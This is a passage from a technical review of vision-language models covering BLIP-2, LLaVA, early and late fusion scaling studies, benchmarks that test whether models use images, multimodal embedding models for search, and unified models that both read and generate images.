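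Training has two stages. In the first, the Q-Former learns from captioned images without the language model, using BLIP's contrastive, captioning and matching objectives. For captioning, each word can attend to the 32 query vectors and to the words before it, but not directly to the encoder's output, so everything the caption needs from the picture must pass through the query vectors. In the second stage, a single layer converts the 32 vectors to the length of the language model's word vectors, and the converted vectors go before the text. The frozen language model then predicts the caption, and training adjusts the Q-Former and the new layer until their output works as a prompt.

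Skipping the first stage lowered question-answering scores substantially with both kinds of language model. The whole process took less than nine days on one machine with 16 GPUs.

The results below involve no fine-tuning on the tasks and no worked examples with pictures. All the BLIP-2 versions use the same vision encoder.

| Model | Language model | Total parameters | VQA v2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
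| Flamingo | Chinchilla | 80 billion | 56.3 | 50.6 |
| BLIP-2 | OPT | 7.8 billion | 52.6 | 36.4 |
| BLIP-2 | FlanT5-XL | 4.1 billion | 63.0 | 40.7 |
| BLIP-2 | FlanT5-XXL | 12.1 billion | 65.0 | 45.9 |

The choice of language model changed the VQA score by more than 10 points. FlanT5 had been instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned on many written instructions paired with the desired responses, and OPT had not. Some of FlanT5's lead may reflect the form of the answers, since the VQA score requires an exact match and only FlanT5's prompt specified a short answer. Flamingo still scored higher on OK-VQA. Li and colleagues suspect this is because its much larger language model contains more knowledge.

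Adding worked examples to the prompt did not improve BLIP-2's answers, although language models normally benefit from them. The Salesforce team attribute this to the training data, where each sample has only one picture and one text, so the model never learns how several pairs in a sequence relate. Flamingo scored 67.6 on VQA with 32 examples, ahead of BLIP-2's best zero-shot result.

### LLaVA: one matrix and written instructions

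Three months later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) simplified the connection further in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. Their model, LLaVA, multiplies each vector from CLIP's vision encoder by one matrix, which converts it to the length of the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, then processes the converted vectors as if they were extra words. Training first adjusts only the matrix, using 595,000 captioned images, and then adjusts the matrix and the language model together, using instructions about pictures.

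Few such instructions existed, so the team had GPT-4 write them. The version they used accepted only text, so for each COCO photograph they gave it the human captions and a list of objects with the coordinates of their boxes. They asked it to write three kinds of text as if it could see the picture. For a photograph of people loading luggage into a car in an underground garage, GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about the vehicle, a full description of the scene, and a reasoning question about what challenges the people face. It produced 158,000 samples.

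Training on these instructions greatly improved LLaVA's answers. The team wrote 90 questions about 30 COCO photographs, and GPT-4 graded LLaVA's answers against reference answers it had written from the photographs' captions and bounding boxes. LLaVA's grade was 85.1% of the reference's after training on all the instructions, 73.8% after training on the conversations alone, and 21.5% without instruction tuning. On 60 questions about more varied pictures, LLaVA scored 67.3%, compared with 38.1% for BLIP-2, which tended to describe the picture instead of doing what the user asked.

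The test probably favours LLaVA, because GPT-4 wrote the training data, the reference answers and the grades. A fluent answer in GPT-4's style could earn a good grade even if it got details of the picture wrong. In one such error that the team describe, LLaVA answered yes when asked whether a fridge contained strawberry yogurt, but the fridge contained strawberries and other yogurt.

Instructions written from captions also can't teach details that the captions leave out. *To See is to Believe* (2023) makes this criticism and replaces the text-only model that wrote the instructions with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

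### Training on text and images together

Flamingo, BLIP-2 and LLaVA add vision to a language model already trained on text, an approach researchers call late fusion. In early fusion, or native multimodal pre-training, the training data includes images from the beginning. Both approaches usually use the same objective, which *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes as predicting the next token in sequences that mix text and images, with the loss computed only on the text tokens.

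Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3*, took a step in this direction with open models of up to 78 billion parameters. They combined the later part of language training with image training in a single stage and updated all the weights, including the vision encoder's. They trained on 50 billion tokens of plain text and 150 billion from image and video data, a ratio they chose by experiment. They call this native pre-training, but to save computation they started from a trained vision encoder and a trained language model, so their method falls between late fusion and training from scratch.

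InternVL3 scored higher than its predecessor, InternVL2.5, on the nine benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues highlight. The gain was 7.3 points on mathematics problems with figures (72.3 to 79.6), 2.1 on college-level questions with images (70.1 to 72.2), and 0.3 on scanned documents (95.1 to 95.4). Joint training may not be the cause, because InternVL3 also had better instruction data, an extra training stage that rewards good answers over bad ones, and a new way of numbering positions. Ordinarily, the 256 vectors for one image tile take up 256 positions in the sequence. InternVL3 can advance the count by as little as 1/256 per vector, so a tile can take up just one position.

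Two studies from 2026 better isolate the effect of joint training. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trained models with no separate vision encoder. A single layer turns image patches into vectors, and the language model learns everything else. They kept the text at 250 billion tokens and added image data equal to 10%, 20% or 30% of that.

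They wanted to know how much more computation a model needs to predict text as well as a model trained only on text.

| Image data, as a share of text tokens | Text training needed, relative to a text-only model | Total computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.952 | 1.10 × 0.952 = 1.047 |
| 20% | 0.915 | 1.20 × 0.915 = 1.098 |
| 30% | 0.899 | 1.30 × 0.899 = 1.169 |

Training on images reduced the amount of text training needed, but the image tokens added more training than this saved, so the total was 4.7% to 16.9% higher. The models could also answer questions about images, and they did better at spatial reasoning problems stated entirely in text. Their average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks was about the same as without images. These figures come from curves fitted to the results of many training runs, and they assume that the developer can choose the best model size for each training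 budget.

*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) compared early and late fusion schedules on the same data, changing only when the models received the image data. The models had 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters and used Google's SigLIP 2 as the vision encoder. Early fusion gave better text prediction, and late fusion gave better caption prediction.

One reason is that training on plain text barely improves caption prediction. By one estimate, a token of plain text helped only 1.3% as much as a token of caption data. For predicting web pages that mix text and images, a token of plain text helped 1.34 times as much as a token of the mixed data, probably because most of what the model predicts there is ordinary prose.

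Late fusion's advantage in predicting captions halved with each fourfold increase in parameters, while its disadvantage in predicting text stayed the same. Liew and colleagues also found that better caption prediction did not lead to better scores on their image benchmarks, and they recommend early fusion for large models. Their largest model is tiny by current standards, so this recommendation is an extrapolation.

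Both late and early fusion are in use in 2026. In July, Wu and colleagues still described late fusion as the dominant approach, but *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a shift away from it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Moonshot AI's K2.5, Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemini as early-fusion models. It also reports that combining the modalities early prevents "vision laziness", in which a model learns too little from its images.

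However, papers do not use these labels consistently. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 report from the developers of K2.5 as an example of late fusion. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* uses "early fusion" only for models that put all inputs into one shared space, and "mid-fusion" for models that feed the output of separate encoders into a joint network. By that definition, the early-fusion models that Liew and colleagues trained would count as mid-fusion.

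### Predicting image scores from text ability

If a vision-language model inherits its abilities from text, its text scores should predict its image scores. Li, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Meituan tested this in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) by training more than 150 vision-language models on 34 language models from seven families. All used the same small connecting network, training recipe and type of vision encoder. The researchers trained the connecting network on about 5 million samples, then the whole model on about 12 million. The experiments took 25,000 GPU-days.

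Parameter count was a poor predictor. Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B are almost the same size, but their image training followed different paths because they had learned different amounts from text. The team therefore measured ability directly. They ran the language models on more than 200 text tests, which they merged and filtered down to 40. Three underlying factors accounted for over 95% of the differences between models, and the text ability score S is a weighted sum of these three. The formula for the average accuracy P on 35 image benchmarks is

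P = A·S + B·ln D + P₀, with B = B₀ − Bₘ·S

D is the amount of image-text training data in billions of tokens. A measures how much text ability carries over, and P₀ is a baseline. B measures how much the model gains from more data. It shrinks as S grows, so stronger language models gain less from added data.

The fitted values for base models, which have had no instruction tuning, are A = 0.212, B₀ = 0.0160 and Bₘ = 0.0078. Among the models with up to 8 billion parameters, S ranges from about −0.37 to 0.34.

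- The stronger model leads by 0.212 × 0.3 − 0.0078 × 0.3 × ln 50 = 0.054, or 5.4 points.
- Doubling the data adds 0.0160 × ln 2 = 0.011, or 1.1 points, to the weaker model.
- It adds (0.0160 − 0.0078 × 0.3) × ln 2 = 0.009, or 0.9 points, to the stronger one.

By this formula, the weaker model would need about 30 times as much image data to catch up.

The average error over 32 language models was 1.29 points, which is weak evidence on its own because the team chose the weights inside S to fit the image scores. Models left out of the fit are a better test. The average error was 1.2 points on two 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which are far larger than the models used to fit the formula. The formula also predicted the scores of whole model families left out of the fit reasonably well. Some of the text tests correlate very closely with particular image tests, and removing those text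 tests raised the error on the 72-billion-parameter models to 1.6 points.

**Base and instruction-tuned models.** Developers often attach vision to an instruction-tuned model, as LLaVA did. In this study, instruction-tuned models started with higher image scores, but Bₘ was a third larger for them, so their gains from more data faded faster. The median estimate is that, on average, the base model of a pair caught up at about 141 billion tokens of image data. The crossover point ranged from 85 billion tokens for Llama-3.2-1B to 588 billion for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and for Falcon3-10B the instruction-tuned version improved faster. Large developers train on far more than this, such as 4.1 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-VL, according to the study. BLIP-2's better results with the instruction-tuned FlanT5 do not conflict with this finding, because its language model was frozen and could not learn from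 image data.

The fit also gives each text test a coefficient for how well it predicts image scores. The coefficients were positive for tests of matching brackets, science knowledge and tracking the shapes of matrices. They were negative for tests of reading comprehension across several sentences and of answering from a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. Li and colleagues suggest that some developers tune their models to text benchmarks in ways that do not help with images.

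This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the formula. The team refitted it under six conditions. In at least five of them, 25 of the 40 tests had positive coefficients and six had negative ones, while the other nine had no stable sign. Those nine included evaluating logical expressions, which had the most negative coefficient in the main fit. When many tests measure overlapping skills, a test can also have a negative coefficient because the other tests already account for what it measures.

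**Kinds of task.** The team also fitted the formula separately to four groups of image benchmarks. The last column gives the gain from doubling the image data, calculated from the average B.

| Benchmarks | A | Average B | Gain from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about pictures | 0.322 | 0.0150 | 1.0 points |
| Documents, tables and charts | 0.228 | 0.0260 | 1.8 points |
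| Science and mathematics | 0.212 | 0.0167 | 1.2 points |
| Avoiding hallucination, following instructions | 0.245 | 0.0073 | 0.5 points |

Image data helped most with documents, where a model has to read what is on the page. The study covers only late fusion with one vision encoder, so it can't show how much a better encoder would change these numbers.

### Answering without looking

Text and image scores may also be linked because a strong language model can answer some questions about a picture from general knowledge, or from the wording of the question, without using the picture. The problem dates back to the first VQA dataset, where always answering "yes" did well on the yes/no questions.

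Liu and colleagues' LLaVA paper reports results on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, some with images. Text-only GPT-4, given two worked examples, scored 82.69% overall and 70.75% on the questions with images, though it could not see the images. LLaVA, fine-tuned on the dataset, scored 88.00% on the questions with images.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) repeats the test with five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions about real images. At least one of the five answered correctly without the image on 46% of the questions. This figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. If five models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time. But technical problems also lowered the figure, since GPT-5.5 returned an empty answer to 79% of the questions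 when tested without the image.

The average gain from seeing the image is more informative. It was 77 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but only 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions. The small gain could mean that the medical questions don't need their images, or that the models can't interpret them.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the picture and so should require looking at the picture. Deleting a random 75% of the image vectors lowered the accuracy of two models by only about 3%. However, the remaining vectors came from all over the picture, and the vision encoder had already mixed information between patches before the deletion, so those vectors may have been enough to tell whether a photograph contains a dog. The result shows that POPE needs little visual detail, but it is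 weak evidence that the models ignore the image.

Removing the whole image shows more clearly whether a model uses it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored between 57% and 94% on 960 questions with the image, and between 49% and 60% without it. The better models clearly used the images, but the weakest model's score with them was no higher than the best score without them.

Benchmark designers have responded by writing questions that are harder to guess. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) varies the phrasing of questions about the same images and includes one version written from the image. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. The version written from the image was the hardest for all the models tested. Knowledge from text alone is of little use on such questions, so a high score is good evidence that a model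 used the image.

Other designers build the check into the benchmark. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish test for vision-language models, runs every model again without the image. It also runs them with the image but without the question, because models can sometimes pick the right option from the list of answers alone.

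## 2024 to 2026: image-text search with general models

A vision-language model such as LLaVA can answer questions about a picture, but searching a large collection with it is as slow as with a fusion encoder. Since 2024, researchers have further trained general vision-language models to produce vectors for fast search, usually called embeddings, as CLIP and CoCa do.

### From predicting words to matching

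*VLM2Vec* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that most later models follow, along with the Massive Multimodal Embedding Benchmark (MMEB) to test it.

A vision-language model computes a vector for every token of its input, and one of these can be stored for search. *CREM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works badly if the model is not trained on matching. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL further, only on writing text about pictures, and its vectors put the right match first for 2.9% of MMEB's queries. Training the same starting model on matching instead raised this to 62.3%.

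A language model is trained to predict the next word from the last token's vector. That vector need not distinguish a photograph of a dog from one of a bridge, since both descriptions may begin with "The", and next-word prediction doesn't pull a photograph's vector towards that of its caption. Some developers therefore change the prompt. *CAFe* (2025), for example, uses "Compress this image/sentence in one word:", so that the next word has to summarise the input.

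Converting a general model for search starts with choosing which vector represents the input. Each token in these models attends only to earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole input. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports MMEB scores of 65.1 for the last token's vector and 42.5 for the average over all tokens. The order of the input probably explains part of this gap. VLM2Vec puts the picture before the instruction, so the instruction can't affect the picture's vectors, and averaging mixes them into the result.

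VLM2Vec is then trained with the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP, but computed only from each query to the candidate matches in the batch. Cosine similarities are multiplied by a fixed scale factor of 50. If the right match has a similarity of 0.80 with the query and a single wrong one has 0.76, the scaled values are 40 and 38, so the right match gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If all 1,023 wrong candidates in a batch of 1,024 have a similarity of 0.76, the probability drops to 0.007 and the loss rises to 4.9. The model therefore has to make finer distinctions when the batch is large. In one VLM2Vec test, raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 improved the MMEB score from 58.2 to 60.1.

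Each query also includes an instruction defining what counts as a match. For one photograph, the right match could be a caption, a similar photograph, the name of the main object or the answer to a question. CLIP gives the photograph the same vector in every case. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, instructions raised the score of one VLM2Vec model from 34.8 to 52.0 but lowered CLIP's from 37.8 to 26.7, probably because CLIP learned from captions and treats an instruction as part of the description.

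### What MMEB measures

MMEB turns 36 datasets into ranking problems. The model computes a vector for the query and for each candidate, and scores a point if the right candidate comes first. There are four groups of tasks:

- **Classification** (10 datasets): a picture, to match with the name of its class.
- **Question answering** (10): a picture and a question, such as "What breed of dog is this?", to match with one of 1,000 answers.
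- **Retrieval** (12): many combinations, such as a caption to match with a photograph, or a photograph and a requested change to match with another photograph.
- **Grounding** (4): a picture and a phrase, to match with a cropped region.

Training data come from 20 of MMEB's 36 datasets, and the other 16 test transfer. Scores fall sharply as the number of candidates grows. One VLM2Vec model scored 76.6 with 100 candidates, 60.1 with the standard 1,000 and 49.5 with 5,000. MMEB scores are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a collection of millions of items.

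The table compares CLIP, the best VLM2Vec model and a 2026 model from Alibaba, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B.

| Task group | CLIP | CLIP, fine-tuned on MMEB | VLM2Vec | Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 42.8 | 55.2 | 61.2 | 74.2 |
| Question answering | 9.1 | 19.7 | 49.9 | 81.1 |
| Retrieval | 53.0 | 53.2 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
| Grounding | 51.8 | 62.2 | 86.1 | 92.3 |
| All 36 datasets | 37.8 | 45.4 | 62.9 | 80.1 |

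VLM2Vec also led on the 16 datasets outside its training data, scoring 57.1 against 42.8 for the fine-tuned CLIP.

MMEB also marks some valid answers wrong. Li and colleagues had an AI judge check 7,200 top-ranked results from a VLM2Vec-style model. The labelled answer came first in 67.1% of cases, and in another 8.2% the judge accepted a different answer as valid.

### Plain captions against composite queries

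Results differ greatly between kinds of query, which the averages do not show. CLIP cannot process a picture and a question together, so Jiang and colleagues added its image vector to its text vector.

| Query | Right match | CLIP | VLM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| News caption | News photograph | 78.9 | 75.4 |
| Everyday caption (COCO) | Photograph | 59.5 | 75.7 |
| Photograph and a requested change (CIRR) | Photograph | 12.6 | 49.9 |
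| Photograph and a question needing outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | Answer | 7.5 | 69.0 |
| Photograph and a question about text in it (TextVQA) | Answer | 7.0 | 62.0 |
| Scanned page and a question (DocVQA) | Answer | 4.0 | 52.0 |

Dual encoders can perform about as well as general models when the query is a plain caption. On Flickr30K, which is not part of MMEB, VLM2Vec ranked the right photograph first for 80.3% of captions, compared with 65.2% for CLIP. MagicLens, a dual encoder built on CLIP or CoCa, reached 79.7%, and CoCa itself had reached 80.4% in 2022.

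The sum of a picture's vector and a question's vector represents what the picture and question contain, but the answer may appear in neither. CLIP's question-answering score was only 19.7 even after fine-tuning on the same data as VLM2Vec.

Composite queries that request a change to a photograph are easier, and the evidence for converted models is weaker on them. UniIR, a version of CLIP trained on a range of retrieval tasks, scored 51.3 on CIRR, slightly ahead of VLM2Vec. On FashionIQ, a similar dataset of clothing photographs, it scored 40.2 against VLM2Vec's 16.2. UniIR was trained on FashionIQ, unlike VLM2Vec, so suitable training data mattered more than a large language model for this kind of query.

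### The strongest models of 2025 and 2026

MMEB-V2 (2025) adds 18 video tasks and 24 tasks on document pages. According to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), image and video tasks still count only the first result, while document tasks use nDCG@5, which gives partial credit for lower places. If only one page is relevant, it earns 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.39 in fifth and nothing below fifth.

Most of the scores below come from a comparison by Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MoEMB*.

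| Model | Images | Video | Document pages | All 78 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM2Vec, 7B version | 65.4 | 33.8 | 34.1 | 48.5 |
| VLM2Vec-V2, 2B | 64.9 | 34.7 | 68.7 | 59.1 |
| MoEMB-A10B | 74.0 | 56.3 | 82.2 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 80.1 | 67.1 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| DME-Large | 81.1 | 74.4 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| WeMM-Embedding-9B | | | | 80.6 |

Tencent's WeMM-Embedding led the official ranking on 24 August 2026. Zhou, Mei and colleagues (*WeMM-Embedding*, 2026) started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and trained it on several hundred million pairs, then on a cleaner set about a tenth as large, with harder wrong answers. Tencent uses the model for search and recommendation in WeChat, where it improved results in 14 live tests.

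Cui and colleagues argue that many leading models score well partly because they were trained on extra data that mirror the format of the tests. This argument favors their own model, MoEMB, which uses only public MMEB data and trails the leaders. Other results suggest that extra data are only part of the explanation. *TSEmbed* (2026) reports 74.7 on the original 36 datasets for a model trained only on MMEB's data, 11.8 points more than VLM2Vec in 2024.

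Better training recipes explain less of the progress than one might expect from how many have been proposed. Li and colleagues tested eight refinements of contrastive training on one model. Tuning settings such as the learning rate had already raised the score of plain contrastive training from 59.8 to 65.1, and seven of the refinements scored between 63.9 and 65.3. Only B3 clearly helped, reaching 69.0. It groups easily confused examples into the same batch and leaves out candidates that would be treated as wrong answers but are probably right.

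MMEB-V3 (2026) has 190 tasks, including text search, audio, and tasks for AI agents such as finding the right tool. Scores on it are much lower. *OmniEVIE* (2026) reports 60.06, against 59.33 for WeMM-Embedding-9B, though its lead shrinks to 0.43 points with the official number of video frames. On MMEB-V2, OmniEVIE is 2.62 points behind WeMM-Embedding.

Training one embedding model for all tasks still reduces accuracy somewhat. Cui and colleagues trained models on either a single group of tasks or the full mixture, and compared them on image classification and image retrieval. The models trained on the full mixture scored 3.0 points lower at 2 billion parameters, 1.9 lower at 9 billion, and 1.1 lower at 35 billion, though the largest model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. They found almost no conflict between the updates that different tasks require, and concluded that the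 small models lack capacity.

### Searching pages as pictures

Companies often need to find a page in a collection of reports, slides or scanned forms. The older method extracts the text with character recognition and searches that, which can lose tables, charts and layout. ColPali, by Faysse and colleagues, searches images of the pages instead. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) reports that ColPali beat systems based on character recognition on ViDoRe, a benchmark released with ColPali.

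ColPali stores many vectors per page. *Argus-Retriever* (2026) explains that a single vector works poorly for pages because the evidence may be in a table cell or a caption. ColPali scores a page by late interaction, which compares every query token with every page vector, keeps the best match score for each token and adds up these scores. For the query "2023 revenue", a page whose best matches are 0.9 for "2023" and 0.8 for "revenue" scores 1.7. A page that mentions 2023 but not revenue might score 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2.

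The drawback of late interaction is storage, because it keeps many vectors for each page. *Query-Aware Token Budgeting for Efficient Late-Interaction Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) cuts the vectors used in the first search 32-fold, from an implied total of roughly 350 per page to about 11. For a million pages, that reduces the total from about 350 million vectors to 11 million, compared with 1 million for a model that uses one vector per page.

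The extra vectors seem to improve accuracy. On ViDoRe V3, a harder version of the benchmark, *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) reported 63.42 for an 8-billion-parameter model, which ranked first in February 2026. *OmniEVIE* measured 58.37 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which stores a single vector, although the two papers may average the scores differently.

A model that can read text in images may still search document pages poorly if it was not trained on such tasks. The 7B version of VLM2Vec, whose training included no such tasks, scored 20.0 on the first ViDoRe tasks, while the smaller VLM2Vec-V2, trained on document pages, scored 74.4. Queries that need reasoning remain hard even for recent models. On MRMR, a benchmark where the right match may be the theorem that solves a problem, the 3B version of MoEMB had the highest average in the comparison by Cui and colleagues, at 51.6, but scored only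 28.2 on mathematics and 11.0 on negation.

### What the larger model costs

A converted model still processes each picture only once, so a search needs as few passes as with CLIP, but each pass takes more computation. The CLIP model in Liu and colleagues' comparison has 0.4 billion parameters, while the converted models mostly have 2 to 9 billion. Larger images also take more computation, though they can improve results. VLM2Vec scored 55.0 with images 336 pixels wide and 62.9 with images 1,344 pixels wide, which have 16 times as many pixels. Cui and colleagues measured about 54 queries a second for MoEMB's 3-billion-parameter version on one Nvidia H200 chip. At that rate, a million pictures would take just over five hours.

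Simple searches don't need much of this computation. When Cui and colleagues took vectors from earlier layers, accuracy at matching one picture with another stopped improving after 4 of the model's 40 layers, though searches guided by text needed far more. A small dual encoder is therefore the sensible choice for searching a photo library by caption, and a converted model is worth using when queries combine pictures with instructions or depend on printed text. For document search, *Granite Embedding Vision R2* reports that ModernVBERT, with about 250 million parameters, comes close to much larger models.

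Some models write out their reasoning before producing a vector, which takes far more compute. Cui and colleagues estimate that, for the text tasks of MMEB-V3, an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model needs 1.7 days of H200 time, while UME-R1, a reasoning model of the same size, needs 431 days for the candidates alone.

### Whether a converted model can still answer

Converting a general model for search damages its ability to answer questions. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on MMEB in the same way as VLM2Vec, then tested it on six question-answering benchmarks. The table shows the results alongside those of CREM, their model trained for both search and question answering.

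| | Original Qwen2-VL | Trained for search only | CREM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks, 2B | 53.5 | 43.4 | 53.1 |
| Open-ended questions (MMVet), 2B | 45.7 | 17.3 | 45.1 |
| Average of six benchmarks, 7B | 64.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 |

The loss was worst on open-ended questions, where the model has to write its own answer. *ReMatch* (2025) found the same problem in captions by two other converted models. The captions were repetitive and in one case mixed in Chinese and Thai, though the paper shows only five examples.

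CREM adds 16 learned tokens after the picture and text, and averages their vectors to get the search vector. It also trains on answering questions, and half the time the answer can draw only on those 16 tokens, so they must hold the information needed to answer. The 2B model scored 66.7 on MMEB, compared with 62.3 for search training alone, and lost only 0.4 points at answering. Simply adding the two losses works less reliably. In *Think Then Embed* (2025), joint training lowered search scores, possibly because the objectives require conflicting changes to the weights.

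One set of weights can therefore both search and answer, but the leading search models of 2026 are still mostly separate copies of general models. WeMM-Embedding, for example, is trained only on matching. Adding search does not have to mean storing a second full set of weights, however. VLM2Vec and MoEMB use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For MoEMB's 35-billion-parameter model, these matrices have 73.6 million parameters, or 0.2% of the total. Removing them restores the original model exactly, so a developer can store one general model and add the matrices only for search.

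## 2024 to 2026: making images with the same model

In early 2024, a typical vision-language model could answer questions about images but could not generate them. Chat assistants that produced images usually wrote a prompt and passed it to a separate image generator. Unified-IO and OFA had used one output layer for both tasks in 2022, with some loss of quality. From 2024, several groups tried this again with larger models.

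### Meaning and detail

To answer "What is the man jumping over?", a model must recognise the man and the fire hydrant in the photograph. It does not need the exact texture of the pavement, and training like CLIP's does little to preserve it because captions seldom mention it. To draw the scene, a model has to produce every pixel, or 786,432 colour values for a 512 by 512 image. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes the features needed for drawing as dense and pixel-level, and those needed for understanding as sparse and semantic.

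Image generators therefore came to rely on autoencoders, pairs of networks in which one compresses a picture and the other restores it. An autoencoder keeps texture and position well, but its training does not link the compressed picture to words.

### Three designs and their losses

| Model | How it reads a picture | How it draws one | Loss for drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Emu3 | Codes | Codes, one at a time | Same as for words |
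| Transfusion | Compressed patches | All patches together, from noise | Squared error |
| BAGEL | Vision encoder and compressed patches | All patches together, from noise | Squared error |
| Janus-Pro | Vision encoder | Codes, one at a time | Same as for words |

Meta's Chameleon and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Emu3, both from 2024, treat a picture as text in another alphabet. Chameleon turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192, according to *MoMa* (2024), a later design built on it. For words and codes alike, the loss is

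loss = −log P(next token | all earlier tokens)

Chameleon used this simple design and was trained from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens. But each code carries only 13 bits, so the 1,024 codes for a picture hold 1,664 bytes, compared with 786,432 bytes for the uncompressed picture. Chameleon's developers acknowledged that the codes reproduce text-heavy pictures badly, which limits how well the model can read the text in them. As with box coordinates, the loss also penalises a nearly identical code as much as a completely different one.

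The second design uses diffusion. In training, a diffusion model receives pictures mixed with random noise and learns to predict the correction that would restore the clean picture. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and applies such corrections over a few dozen steps, guided by the caption.

Transfusion (2024) does this inside the transformer that also predicts words. Each word attends only to what came before it, while the patches of a picture attend to one another in both directions, because the model cleans them all at once. Many newer models use a version of diffusion called flow matching, which Jadon, Pariza and colleagues write out in *Open Vision Banana* (2026). The software picks a random t between 0 and 1 for each picture and computes

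mixture = (1 − t) × clean + t × noise

loss = (prediction − (noise − clean))²

averaged over all the numbers that represent the picture. Suppose one of these numbers is 0.8, its noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the right prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. If the model predicts −1.0, the loss is 0.04. Subtracting t times the prediction from the mixture gives the model's estimate of the clean value, 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Here a near miss costs little, unlike with codes.

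The total loss is the text loss plus a weighted image loss. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, which trains models of this kind, uses a weight of 3. Its models generate an image in 25 steps, while Chameleon takes 1,024 because it generates the image's codes one at a time.

ByteDance's BAGEL (2025) combines the same two losses but shares fewer weights. One set of transformer weights handles words and the vectors from a vision encoder, and another handles the compressed patches. The two sets exchange information through attention.

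DeepSeek's Janus-Pro (2025) uses a vision encoder to produce vectors for understanding images and a separate tokenizer to produce codes for generating them. One transformer processes both. Janus-Pro has the same loss as Chameleon and differs only in how images enter the model. Because the two tasks have separate inputs, the encoder does not have to preserve every texture and the codes do not have to capture an image's meaning.

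The two kinds of representation are no longer as separate as these designs imply. The default model in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* generates images by denoising vectors of the kind Google's SigLIP 2 encoder produces, and a separately trained decoder converts the result into pixels. One set of 256 vectors per image then serves for both understanding and generation.

### Training with and without drawing

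Combining image understanding and generation in one model does not guarantee that either improves the other. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested whether each helps the other in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* by training the same network on understanding alone, on generation alone and on both. They started from a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and gave it raw pixels, so that a pre-trained vision encoder could not mask the effects.

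They also varied which weights process pictures. In the shared design, one set of weights handles both text and pictures. In the second design, a new branch handles all pictures and the language model handles only text. In the third design, the language model also reads pictures, and the new branch only draws them.

| Design | Trained on | Text and charts | Visual and spatial questions | Match with the prompt (GenEval2) | Predicted human preference (HPSv3) |
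|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | One ability | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| Shared | Both | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
| Branch for all pictures | One ability | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| Branch for all pictures | Both | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
| Branch for drawing only | Both | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

When all weights were shared, training on image generation raised scores on visual and spatial questions by about one point. Training on understanding made the generated images look worse but hardly changed how well they matched the prompt. When all images went through a separate branch instead, generation improved by about 6 points on GenEval2, and understanding fell by 2 to 5 points.

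The third design avoided both losses. Trained only on understanding, it would be the same as the shared design, and trained only on generation, it would be almost the same as the second, so their single-task results are reasonable baselines. Compared with those baselines, joint training gained 1.7 points on visual and spatial questions and 6.4 on GenEval2. Part of the gain may come from restoring partly hidden pictures, an additional task that Wu and colleagues gave only to this design.

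They then tried tasks where reading and drawing depend on the same knowledge. For geometry, they added data on drawing and editing diagrams to a set of 965,000 mathematics problems. As a control, they turned the same diagrams into tasks where the model described them in words.

| Training | Geometry3K | PGPS9K | MathVerse | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems only | 59.90 | 72.40 | 60.13 | 71.80 |
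| Problems and descriptions of diagrams | 63.56 | 73.90 | 59.11 | 73.60 |
| Problems and drawing of diagrams | 65.39 | 73.40 | 63.15 | 74.30 |

Drawing diagrams beat describing them on three of the four tests, so the benefit did not come only from seeing more diagrams. On Geometry3K, however, describing them accounted for 3.7 of the 5.5 points gained.

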